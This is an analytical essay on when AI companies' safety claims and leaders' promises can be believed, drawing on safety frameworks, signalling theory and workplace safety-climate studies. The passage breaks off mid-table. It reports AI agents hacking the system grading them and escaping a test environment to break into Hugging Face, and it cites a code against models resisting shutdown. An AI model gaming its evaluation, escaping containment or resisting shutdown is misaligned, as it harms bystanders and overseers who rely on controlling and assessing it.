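# How leadership shapes whether AI companies' safety claims can be believed

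## What is human-centred leadership, and what kinds of safety claim do AI leaders make?

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) companies train models that are among the most capable available. Several of their leaders have warned that people could lose control of such systems, while telling the public that their own companies will build them responsibly. Outsiders can check little of this because the companies hold the models, the test results and the records of who decided what. Outsiders therefore depend on safety claims, which are statements by a company or its leaders that a model is safe, that the company will act in a certain way, or that the company holds certain values.

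Leaders make many of these claims themselves, in essays, interviews and posts. They also control much of what determines whether the claims prove true, such as budgets, launch dates, hiring and the standing of employees who raise problems. Aviation and nuclear power faced the same difficulty decades earlier, when they had to work out how a manager's stated concern for safety reaches pilots and reactor operators. Much of the vocabulary in the AI debate comes from those industries.

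Six companies matter most here. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind from its co-founder Demis Hassabis, who became DeepMind's chair and chief scientist of the parent company, Alphabet (Daily Sabah, *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*). At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and Alexandr Wang is chief AI officer. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts how one phone call led to the unit Wang now leads. Elon Musk oversees xAI. Satya Nadella is chief executive of Microsoft, where Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, heads the AI division.

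### Claims about models, promises about conduct, statements of values

A claim about a model is a claim that a system has some property, such as being unable to help an amateur build a weapon or having met the company's standard before release. Suleyman (2025) made a loose claim of this kind in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human performance, "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges" if companies build it for particular fields such as medicine. He uses "alignment" to mean making a system care enough about people not to harm them, and "containment" to mean securing and controlling it. The claim is plausible, since a narrower system has fewer ways to act in the world. But most of the systems he has in mind don't exist yet, so nobody can test them.

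*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case, the stricter form of safety claim, as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. The company may argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. According to Business Today, Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI now prepares safety cases before runs of reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward) that it expects to raise a model's capabilities significantly. An outsider would need to read both the argument and the evidence to judge such a case.

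Promises about conduct concern what the company itself will do. The best-known example is the pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if adequate safeguards are not ready. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which Stelling and colleagues quote, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards in place; Anthropic has since changed that commitment. Such a promise sets out what the company will do and under what condition, so an outsider with enough information can eventually tell whether the company kept it. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman holds that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. That is also a claim about conduct, but it names no event that would oblige OpenAI to slow down, and it is hard to imagine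 what evidence would prove the company had broken its word.

Statements of values are looser still. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026 under the names of Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, opens with OpenAI's "core belief" that AI should maximise human empowerment and keep people in control of the future. A belief like this sets a goal without committing the company to a particular way of reaching it, and OpenAI has been frank about that. Altman published five principles in April 2026, and the fifth, adaptability, expressly reserves the right to change course. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* treated them as partly a defence of business decisions, since the principle of universal prosperity also justifies buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively modest revenue. Altman conceded that such purchases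 look "weird", but answered that the cost of AI infrastructure has to fall dramatically.

Most real documents mix these kinds of claim, and a reader has to separate them. For example, OpenAI's November essay, as summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, proposes that companies should pass successive capability thresholds only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. OpenAI also promises to publish its own progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it treats as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. This is a small promise that outsiders can easily check. The essay concludes with a much larger commitment, that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. To hold the company to that, an outsider would have to know who at OpenAI decides that control is at stake, and on what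 evidence.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

Companies collect their more formal promises in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how they will find, measure and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies published frameworks following the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared all twelve with practices from older high-risk industries.

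On their account, a full framework starts with risk identification. The company lists known dangers (such as help with biological weapons), looks for unknown ones, and models how each could cause harm.

It then analyses and evaluates those risks. At this stage it should state its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept, and translate that into pairs of thresholds, one for danger and one for protection. For example, a company might decide that once a model answers a certain share of expert questions about pathogens, its filters must block a certain share of attempts to extract that knowledge. If the model crosses the first threshold while the filters fall short of the second, the framework should commit the company to pause development or deployment until the filters meet it.

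Risk treatment covers protections, including security against model theft and safeguards against misuse, such as filters and monitoring. Where these are not enough, the company needs positive evidence that the model is safe. The remaining part, risk governance, sets out who makes these decisions and who verifies them.

By this measure, the published frameworks left out a great deal. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they calculate that a company adopting the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%. The shortfall was largest in governance, which bears most directly on leadership. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final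 decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail a role resembling an executive risk officer. These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it wrote.

The wording of these frameworks has begun to matter in law. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The European Union's code of practice also asks its signatories for a framework, and for a healthy risk culture. Altman has argued that the existing frameworks were useful for their time. In his September posts, which The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes at length, he said that they dealt mainly with deploying finished models and that companies now need tools for models still in development. This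 criticism applies less to Anthropic's older promise, which covered training as well as release.

### Shneiderman's human-centred AI

Even if a framework names the person who decides, it cannot ensure that they will consider the public. The work of Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is a good place to start on that problem.

Shneiderman began with the design of machines. Engineers had long ranked automated systems on a single scale, from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the human. On that scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, put automation and human control on separate scales and argued that designers can often achieve high levels of both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and lets the surgeon make more precise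 incisions in organs that are hard to reach. He allowed for exceptions: an airbag has to deploy without human input, and people play the piano because they want to do it themselves. Shneiderman (2022), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a summary that accompanied his book of that year, described the goal as technology that amplifies and empowers people rather than replacing them.

Good design also depends on the organisation around the designers. In *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2020) lists fifteen recommendations, from engineering practices for a team to independent oversight for a whole industry. Five concern management and describe how an organisation builds a safety culture.

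The first of the five recommendations is that leaders commit to safety. They can show employees this commitment by restating it often, giving it money and staff, and dealing openly with failures. Hiring and training should also reflect it, with safety written into job descriptions and staff rehearsing for emergencies. Third, the company should report failures and near misses extensively. A near miss is an error or dangerous practice that by luck caused no serious harm, and American aviation has a public system for collecting them. Fourth, internal review boards should meet regularly to discuss past problems and future plans, much as hospital boards review incidents every month. Finally, the company should align with standard practice in its industry, for instance by taking part in the bodies that write technical standards.

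Inspectors of nuclear plants look for similar things. According to *Affirmative safety*, a 2024 proposal for regulating high-risk AI, expert teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency assess a plant's safety culture by examining points that include leadership commitment, training, systems for reporting risk, employees' understanding of the risks, and the resources that management allocates to safety. Resources deserve attention because spending on safety is harder to fake than public statements about it.

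Sceptics of Shneiderman's programme expect deadlines and competition to make leaders' commitment to safety modest and fleeting. He takes the worry seriously, and replies that organisations can issue annual safety reports with standard measures and accept independent oversight. This is sensible, but it shifts much of the responsibility from leaders to the people who check them.

Frontier AI raises a further difficulty because near-miss systems depend on errors that have already happened, and work best where small errors are common and resemble the large ones. Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from frontier AI could be irreversible or global, which would remove the feedback that let older industries improve step by step. A company that relied on incident reports alone could catch recurring faults but would struggle to foresee new ones. Still, incidents do occur, and they would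 give a review board of the kind Shneiderman describes plenty to learn from. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* recounts that in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked into the system that was grading their performance.

### Leadership, staff management and messaging

Shneiderman's idea about the design of machines, applied to running a company, suggests that human-centred leadership means judging decisions by their effects on users, staff and the public, and organising the company so that those effects count. How the company is organised matters because a chief executive may care sincerely about the public and still run a company in which an engineer who delays a launch loses influence.

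People-first management is narrower than human-centred leadership. It concerns how a company treats its own employees, including their pay, their workload and whether managers listen to them. It may well help safety, since an employee who trusts a manager has less reason to hide a mistake. But a company can treat its employees well without considering how its products affect anyone else.

Humanist language in company messaging is a separate matter, and AI leaders now use a lot of it. Suleyman defines "humanist superintelligence" as very advanced AI that always serves people and humanity. Altman declared OpenAI "unapologetically on Team Humanity". The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* reports a November 2026 post in which Wang wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Leaders at three competing companies are saying nearly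 the same thing, so their words do not help an outsider tell the companies apart.

The language can still have substance. Suleyman tied his phrase to design choices, including real restrictions on autonomy and a rule that avoiding harm comes before acceleration. He also admitted that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how to contain a system that keeps getting smarter. In 2026 Microsoft turned the idea into a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. Under the draft, according to Digital Trends, Microsoft's models must not resist shutdown or hide their reasoning from reviewers, and should fail a task rather than break a rule.

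ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft was not yet training any model on these principles. The company opened a six-week public consultation and said a revised version would guide its models from 2027. So the company has moved from stating values to promising conduct, but has not yet claimed that any particular model meets the code. The rules in these accounts apply to models and do not specify which manager at Microsoft may hold back a release, which is the sort of question human-centred leadership is about.

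### Two hard cases

Suppose a chief executive pays employees well, listens to them and treats them fairly, but releases a model with a known, serious flaw because a rival is about to release first. The people concerned include staff, but also the users and bystanders who will bear the risk and had no say in it. By the definition above, this leader is not human-centred, because treating employees well does not make up for putting others at risk. The employees may also know about the flaw and feel free to mention it, yet have no power to stop the release.

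Leaders who protect users by overriding their choices are a harder case. Human-centred AI need not always defer to the user, since Shneiderman warns against excessive human control as well as excessive automation. He approves of ignition locks that stop a drunk driver from starting a car, and of systems that prevent train drivers from taking curves too fast. Both overrule the person at the controls to protect that person and others.

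His example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, an aircraft that suffered fatal crashes. Like the car that will not start when its driver fails a breath test, MCAS could act against the person at the controls. Its designers believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the user manual, and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override. The driver, by contrast, knows why the car will not start. A protective override is much easier to defend when the people subject to it know it exists and someone has planned for its failure.

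AI companies make this choice every time they decide what a model will refuse to do. Microsoft's draft code ranks absolute constraints first, then the policies of the business that deploys the model, then the user's preferences. OpenAI's April principles start with broad autonomy for users, though The Decoder notes that OpenAI also promises to err on the side of caution when in doubt and to loosen restrictions as evidence grows. Either approach could be human-centred, depending largely on whether the company looks as hard for the harm done by refusing as for the harm done by allowing. A company may have its model decline a frank medical question to protect the patient or to avoid a bad headline, and the refusal looks the same from outside. The definition requires leaders to consider both a user's freedom and a stranger's safety and to be able to show how they did so, but it doesn't specify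 how to weigh one against the other.

Boeing shows how far a company's decisions can depart from the values it professes. Aviation is known for its safety culture, yet *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes Boeing's culture as a breeding ground for irresponsible decisions and unsafe design choices. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, cautions against treating safety culture as a tool that a company can simply deploy. It describes culture as a kind of permission that allows a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety requires it, especially when incentives discourage doing so.

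The counterpart in a frontier AI company would be an engineer who can delay a training run that the chief executive wants to start. The public hears the chief executive directly, but what the chief executive says affects the training run only through that engineer, the manager who sets the deadline and the directors who set the chief executive's pay. What has to be true inside a company for its leader's words to predict what it does?

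## When should an outsider believe a company's safety claim?

An outsider judging a frontier AI company's claims is in much the same position as an employer judging a job applicant, or a government judging a rival. The party being judged knows its own intentions and has a reason to present them favourably. Economists and strategists, who have studied such situations for decades, advise asking what a dishonest speaker would have done in the same position. A claim is credible if a careless company would be unlikely or unable to make it and keep to it.

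### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up. An AI company that tests its models thoroughly will announce that it takes safety seriously, and so will one that hardly tests them, since both want customers and lenient regulators. The announcement may be true, but it barely helps a listener tell the two companies apart.

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence showed how an act can be better evidence than a claim. In his model, employers cannot observe an applicant's ability, but they can see a degree. Spence assumed that education does not make workers more productive. A degree can still be informative if able people find it easier to earn, because less able people will then decide that it is not worth the effort. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) applies the same logic to states. A government that is willing to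 fight can distinguish itself from one that is bluffing by doing something the bluffer would not find worthwhile.

For AI companies, a signal separates the careful from the careless when the benefit of being believed covers the careful company's cost but not the careless one's:

cost to a careful company < benefit of being believed < cost to a careless company

An act that is good evidence of a company's care one year can become weak evidence a few years later, because more money depends on looking careful. Suppose a company can delay a launch for three months while outside experts test the model, and a reputation for safety is worth $200 million to it. The delay costs a careful company $100 million and a careless one $400 million, because the careless company has to repair the faults the testers find. Only the careful company accepts the delay. If the market grows until the reputation is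 worth $500 million, both accept, and the delay no longer shows outsiders which company is careful.

The careless company may also have more to gain from being believed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It finds that spending money up front would not convince them, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from appearing harmless and so will spend the money too. Likewise, a careless AI company may fear strict regulation more than a careful one does, and so have more reason to imitate its careful rival.

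Some signals are also easier to fake than others. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term *fakeability* for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to indicate. A company can fill a safety report with its most flattering tests, but the results would be harder to fake if outsiders chose and ran the tests.

### How far a claim should change an outsider's mind

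Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how large the difference is. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and the company then states that it puts safety first. If 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones would make this statement, the outsider multiplies the even starting odds by 95/90, which gives odds of about 1.06 to 1. The outsider's belief that the company is careful rises from 50% to about 51%.

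Now suppose the company makes a sacrifice, such as accepting the three-month delay, that 60% of careful companies would make but only 10% of careless ones would. The odds that the company is careful rise to 6 to 1, or about 86%.

These invented figures illustrate the reasoning. The outsider learns from the ratio between the two percentages, and what the company gives up by accepting the delay matters only through its effect on that ratio. If half of all careless companies would also accept the delay, confidence would reach only 55%, however much the company loses by it. Declining the delay is also evidence, though weaker. Confidence in a company that declines would fall to about 31%, since four in ten careful companies would also decline. The result also depends on the outsider's initial confidence. An outsider who started at 20% would reach 60% after seeing the company accept.

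Repeating a statement that is easy to make adds very little to its credibility. A careless company willing to say once that it puts safety first will also say it at every conference.

### Promises that bind

A signal is evidence of what a company is like, while a binding commitment changes what the company will have reason to do later, so a commitment can work even on a company with poor intentions. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, considered it a paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ..." (quoted by Patell and Guest). The American garrison in West Berlin, for example, was too small to stop a Soviet army, but its destruction would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war.

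Quek sorts costly signals into four types, according to when the sender bears the cost and whether keeping the promise changes it. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied them to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Type of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
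| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks the promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender recovers some or all of the cost | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

A company that built an expensive testing laboratory last year showed that its leaders were willing to spend money on safety at the time. But the money is gone whether or not they act on the results, so the laboratory does little to stop them from ignoring a bad result. A contract that made the company pay a large penalty for releasing an untested model would give them a reason to heed the results.

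Quek also tested how people respond to these costs. He asked 1,707 American adults to rate, from 0 to 6, how likely an invented country was to carry out a threat of war, and told them the threat's cost on a scale from 0 to 10. When the cost was sunk, threats that cost 0, 2 and 10 had average scores of 3.42, 2.99 and 4.27. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Tying hands and instalments produced a similar pattern, in which a small cost did not make the threat more credible. Reducible costs were the exception, with average credibility rising from 3.11 to 4.04 and then to 4.95 as the cost rose.

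The experiment measured what people believed about a fictional war, so it is only a loose guide to how they would judge an AI company. It does suggest that token gestures persuade few people, and that a deposit the company gets back if it keeps its word may be worth trying. Patell and Guest discuss such a scheme for states, in which a government would put assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise, though they concede that this is well outside normal policy.

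Most AI companies rely on public promises instead. Breaking one may damage a company's reputation, provided that the public can recognise the breach and still has some way to punish it. Patell and Guest doubt that this would restrain a state that had become overwhelmingly powerful, because it might no longer need anyone's goodwill. They call this the power shift problem. Similarly, a company could care less about its reputation once its customers cannot do without its products. In CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, Imbrie and his co-authors add that commercial firms may think about these consequences differently from governments, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the theory to companies at all.

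### Claims that outsiders can check

The honesty of the person making a claim matters much less if an outsider can examine the evidence for it. Brundage, Avin and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, based a programme for AI companies on this idea in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They observed that companies were adopting ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether anyone followed them.

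Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a statement precise enough to be false, which people can assess with evidence and arguments. They do not expect certainty. Their model is air travel, where passengers rely on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround an aircraft manufacturer and largely ignore its safety publicity. They admit that recent crashes show that even this system is imperfect.

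Their list of typical claims ranges from specific to very broad. A company might promise to follow its published rules for using data, which an auditor with access to its records could check. It might also promise to act in line with society's interests. No auditor could check that promise as it stands, because people disagree about what those interests are. The company would have to break it into smaller claims and produce evidence for each, much as a safety case does.

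Verification can also help companies trust one another. A company that cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting corners is under pressure to do so itself, and Brundage and colleagues warn that unverifiable claims could worsen this race to cut corners. But some important claims are hard to check. Patell and Guest point out the difficulty of verifying that something does not exist, such as a powerful model that its developer has kept secret. Even a true claim may not be reassuring, because a company can truthfully report that its model passed a test that was too easy. External reviews are therefore most useful when the reviewers can question the test as well as the score.

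### Why a sincere leader is not enough

Much public discussion of AI companies is about whether their chief executives mean what they say. Suppose a chief executive promises to stop training a model if it becomes dangerous. For an outsider to rely on that promise, the chief executive must mean it and have the power to carry it out, which may depend on directors, investors or a government. The chief executive must also still have that intention and power when the time comes to act, perhaps years later.

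Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that a leader means a promise, a 0.8 chance that a leader who means it has the power to keep it, and a 0.7 chance that a leader with both the intention and the power still has them when the promise falls due. The chance that the leader keeps the promise is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5, even though the leader is very probably sincere.

If the outsider were certain that the leader was sincere, the figure would rise only to 56%. It would rise to 72% if the outsider were instead certain that the leader would keep both their power and their view. With these illustrative numbers, an outsider would do better to study the company's ownership and the board's powers than to watch another interview with the chief executive.

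The calculation leaves out a leader who never meant the promise but keeps it anyway because the penalties under a regulation or contract are too high. Binding commitments are valuable because they make this outcome more likely. Brundage and colleagues draw on an account of trustworthiness that covers both leaders who mean their promises and those who keep them only because of such penalties. It combines benevolence, ability (the skills and resources to reach a goal) and integrity. They take integrity to require enough transparency and the right incentives for consistent follow-through.

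Time is the hardest condition to assess. Patell and Guest use the term "type shift" for the possibility that a state's intentions will change, either because new people take over or because the same people come to want different things. AI companies are younger than states and can change faster. For example, after Google DeepMind's leadership changed, any personal promise Demis Hassabis had made about running the laboratory depended partly on his successor.

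### Altman's request for trust

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco on 15 September, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called this "obviously a terrifying incident", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 'the world is right to be afraid'* (2026). He nonetheless said that the world should trust AI companies to do the right thing, because it is right and because they understand how much is at stake.

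Altman's stated confidence that the industry can police AI safety is weak evidence, because a careless company would have said much the same. Such a company also had a strong motive to say it that week, when policymakers were debating whether AI needed new regulation (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'Confident' Industry Can Police AI Safety*, 2026). Altman also said that people were right to fear that a few AI companies could gain too much power over the economy and push their worldview on others, a concession that a simple sales pitch would have left out (Constantin, *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*, 2026). His candour is welcome, but if that fear is justified, outsiders are also justified in demanding something firmer than trust.

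Altman also made promises that deserve more attention than the request itself. In LBC's *'You can trust us', Open AI boss Sam Altman insists*, he promised to keep safety "way ahead of capabilities" and said that companies would otherwise slow down or stop. Two weeks earlier, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he had told Axios that he expected progress on alignment and safety to set OpenAI's pace from then on. Slowing down or stopping is at least a specific action, but Altman again named no event that would require it.

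Some companies had suggested that they would act responsibly only if their rivals did. Altman objected that the public wants safety "no matter what", as quoted in Financial Express' *AI safety debate takes centre stage at Dreamforce*. An unconditional promise is easier to judge, since the company cannot use a competitor's behavior as an excuse for breaking it. It is also harder to keep, because the company may have to slow down while others race ahead. Unless something binds the company, outsiders have more reason to doubt that it will keep such a promise.

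Altman's power to keep these promises is also limited. He expressed confidence in the whole industry, but he does not run Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI, and even his position at OpenAI is not guaranteed. Asked at a Bloomberg conference in 2023 whether the world should trust him, he replied, "You shouldn't." Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* records his reasons: no one person or company should have that much trust, and OpenAI's board could dismiss him. He also supported external audits for the most powerful models. His 2023 answer was the better guide for an outsider because it directed people towards checks on his power, although he could argue that trusting an industry is different from trusting one man.

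Actions that required OpenAI to give something up would be better evidence of its commitment to safety than the speech. Financial Express' *'Trust us': Billionaire Sam Altman hits back at AI debate 'framing'* reports that, days before the speech, Altman announced that the company would not sell shares to the public that year and cited safety. The decision is evidence if OpenAI gave up a profitable listing for that reason. But companies postpone listings for many reasons, and a company careless about safety would also have waited if it expected a poor share price. Stronger candidates for such evidence from 2026 include OpenAI's decision to shelve a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", as Drew (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Has a Strong Legal Case Against Trump's DoD*.

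### Judgement and character

There is still a serious case for relying on leaders' judgement. People write rules for the events they can imagine, and frontier AI keeps producing others. A rule about releasing finished models would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was testing a model. In such an event, someone has to decide quickly what to shut down, and people inside the company usually know the system best. At Dreamforce, Altman argued that some accidents are unavoidable with a new technology and that the industry should learn from each one, as aviation does.

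Leaders may also show restraint that no rule requires. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and held it back to avoid starting a race. By his account, reported by NDTV, the company lost its market lead as a result. A law written in 2022 is unlikely to have required this delay.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, took the argument further at the same conference. He said that a company should not release a product unless it is confident the product is safe, and that no new laws are necessary, according to ITPro's *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (2026). Huang expects market forces to keep companies in line, and they may do so when a faulty product harms the customer who bought it. But Hugging Face was a bystander, and a company can harm a bystander without losing sales.

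Freese (2026), in *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, rejects relying on a leader's character at all. Nobody, she writes, bases food safety on the hope that a chief executive cares about salmonella. A responsible leader can leave or change their mind, and investors can start to demand something else. Important safeguards should survive these changes, so she wants rules, liability and independent oversight to provide the protection that people now expect from a leader's character.

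Freese has the stronger argument, although her safeguards would not remove the need for judgement. Aviation is heavily regulated, but a captain still decides whether to abandon a landing. Captains have long training, and investigators can examine the flight recorders afterwards. An AI company could give its leaders similar freedom in an emergency and require them to record what they decided and why. In CBS News' *Dreamforce 2026 conference kicks off in San Francisco* (2026), Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, came close to this position when he said that companies should choose their own pace "and then they should be held accountable". Holding them accountable would require outsiders to learn who made a decision and on what evidence, and someone would need the power to penalise reckless decisions.

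## Do leaders change how safely an organisation works?

Factories, refineries and hospitals have recorded injuries and errors for decades, so researchers can compare how managers lead with how often people get hurt. AI companies have no comparable record. In the older industries, managers seem to affect safety, and much of that influence comes from immediate supervisors. But most of this evidence concerns minor, frequent injuries, and a company can get better at preventing those while a much larger hazard grows.

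### Safety climate and behavioural integrity

Nearly every company tells its employees that safety comes first, so employees judge its importance by what their managers do when it would slow the work down. Dov Zohar, an organisational psychologist at the Technion in Israel, studies safety climate, which is employees' shared perception of how much safety counts when it conflicts with speed or output.

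Researchers measure safety climate with questionnaires. *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) used 16 statements about a worker's direct supervisor, which workers rated from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). One statement was that the supervisor insists on protective equipment even when it is uncomfortable. *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) asked workers whether their supervisor puts speed before the rules under pressure. Researchers usually average the answers within a team if its members broadly agree.

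Tony Simons, a management scholar at Cornell University, developed the related idea of behavioural integrity, which is how closely employees think a leader's actions match their words. Employees rate, for example, whether their manager keeps promises and practises what they preach. The measure doesn't assess whether the manager's values are good, so a manager who openly puts output before safety, and acts accordingly, could score well even if the team's safety climate is very poor.

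Both measures record what employees believe about their managers. A chief executive may be sincere about safety and still score badly, because employees act on the priorities they see.

### What the surveys found

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies from workplaces that included steel mills, mines, shops and hospitals. It reported correlations corrected for unreliable measurement. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. "Leadership" here means how employees think their manager behaves in general, while "safety climate" is specifically about safety.

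| What employees rated | Correlation with safe behaviour | Correlation with accidents and injuries | Evidence on accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership, individual ratings | 0.31 | −0.16 | 7 samples, 1,585 people |
| Safety climate, individual ratings | 0.49 | −0.14 | 27 samples, 27,639 people |
| Safety climate, shared by a group | 0.51 | −0.39 | 13 samples, 421 groups |

Employees who thought well of their managers behaved more safely and had slightly fewer accidents. Based on squared correlations, ratings of leadership account for less than 3% of the variation in accidents between individuals, and shared safety climate accounts for about 15% of the variation between groups. The second figure is larger partly because chance affects a group's accident record less than an individual's, so it does not show that climate matters five times as much as leadership.

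*Safety leadership* (Clarke, 2013) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that compares styles of leadership. Leaders who actively monitor the work and correct mistakes had more effect on whether employees followed safety rules than leaders who inspire people towards a shared goal, who mainly encouraged voluntary contributions to safety. Safety climate accounted for part of leadership's link with rule-following and all of its link with voluntary contributions. This fits the explanation that leaders change what employees think has priority, and employees then act on it. Voluntary contributions would matter a great deal in an AI company, where an engineer may notice an odd result that no rule required anyone to look for.

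Simons, Leroy and colleagues (2015), in *How leader alignment of words and deeds impacts followers*, found that behavioural integrity had stronger effects than moral integrity on employees' trust, their job performance and their willingness to do more than the job required. The measure of moral integrity also includes the leader's ethics. In twelve earlier studies, the average correlation between behavioural integrity and attitudes such as job satisfaction and commitment was 0.48. Leaders whose actions contradict what they say about safety therefore risk losing employees' trust. It is reasonable to infer that this also causes accidents, but these outcomes do not include accidents.

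In surveys of this kind, the same employee often rates both the manager and the outcome, so someone who is content at work may give high marks to everything. In the studies of individual safety climate that Christian and colleagues collected, 92% of the outcomes came from employees' own reports, but they found no sign that this had inflated the results. Group safety climate correlated more strongly with accidents in medical and official records (−0.42) than with accidents that employees reported themselves (−0.21), although the second figure comes from just two samples.

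A team may rate its supervisor poorly because it has just had a serious accident. Research on safety leadership also shows signs of publication bias, meaning that studies which find an effect are more likely to be published. To learn whether leaders cause differences in safety, researchers have to change what leaders do and measure the results.

### Experiments with supervisors

*Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) describes an experiment in a metal-processing plant. Researchers repeatedly asked workers about their latest conversation with their supervisor, and told each supervisor every week how often safety had come up. The supervisors' own managers saw the same figures and made it clear that safety had high priority. The share of conversations that touched on safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. Minor injuries fell significantly in the 18 groups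 whose supervisors received feedback and did not change in the 18 comparison groups.

Zohar and Luria use the way people learn from experience to explain why talk can prevent injuries. The extra time and discomfort of working safely are immediate, but the reward is an accident that does not happen. A worker who leaves off the safety glasses usually finishes sooner and comes to no harm, and so learns the wrong lesson. A supervisor who notices and comments gives the worker an immediate reason to work safely.

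Zohar and Luria then tried similar feedback in three more plants. One was an oil refinery whose senior managers already knew the site was extremely dangerous, because a large oil depot and several chemical plants stood nearby. Earlier programmes aimed at the workers had brought no lasting change. After three months of feedback to supervisors and four months of follow-up, safety came up in about 70% of conversations in the refining section, up from 35%. Observed unsafe acts there fell from about 20% to nearly zero. Unsafe acts also fell to nearly zero at a plant making pasta and baked goods.

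The third plant, a dairy, improved less. Safety came up in only about half of conversations by the end, and unsafe acts levelled off at nearly 30%. The supervisors' comments had the least effect here, where working safely was most inconvenient. Many workers went on wedging doors open, because closing a door meant stopping a cart or forklift twice.

None of the three plants had a comparison group, so other changes may have helped. At the baked-goods plant, for instance, a new majority owner had already spent months pushing for better safety. The observers also counted a few behaviours that supervisors were likely to watch, and less visible risks may have continued.

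The 2014 experiment dealt with most of these problems. Zohar and Polachek randomly assigned half of the supervisors of 26 teams at a company that builds sections of large metal structures to receive feedback. (One supervisor declined because he was about to retire, so the researchers swapped his team with another.) They telephoned seven to nine workers in each team and asked how much importance the supervisor had given to safety, speed and teamwork in their last conversation. Each supervisor in the feedback group then met twice with a graduate student, six weeks apart, for 30 to 45 minutes each time. The student showed them the results and asked them to choose a target.

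| Measure | Teams with feedback, before and after | Teams without feedback, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Workers' own reports of safe behaviour (1 to 5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 |
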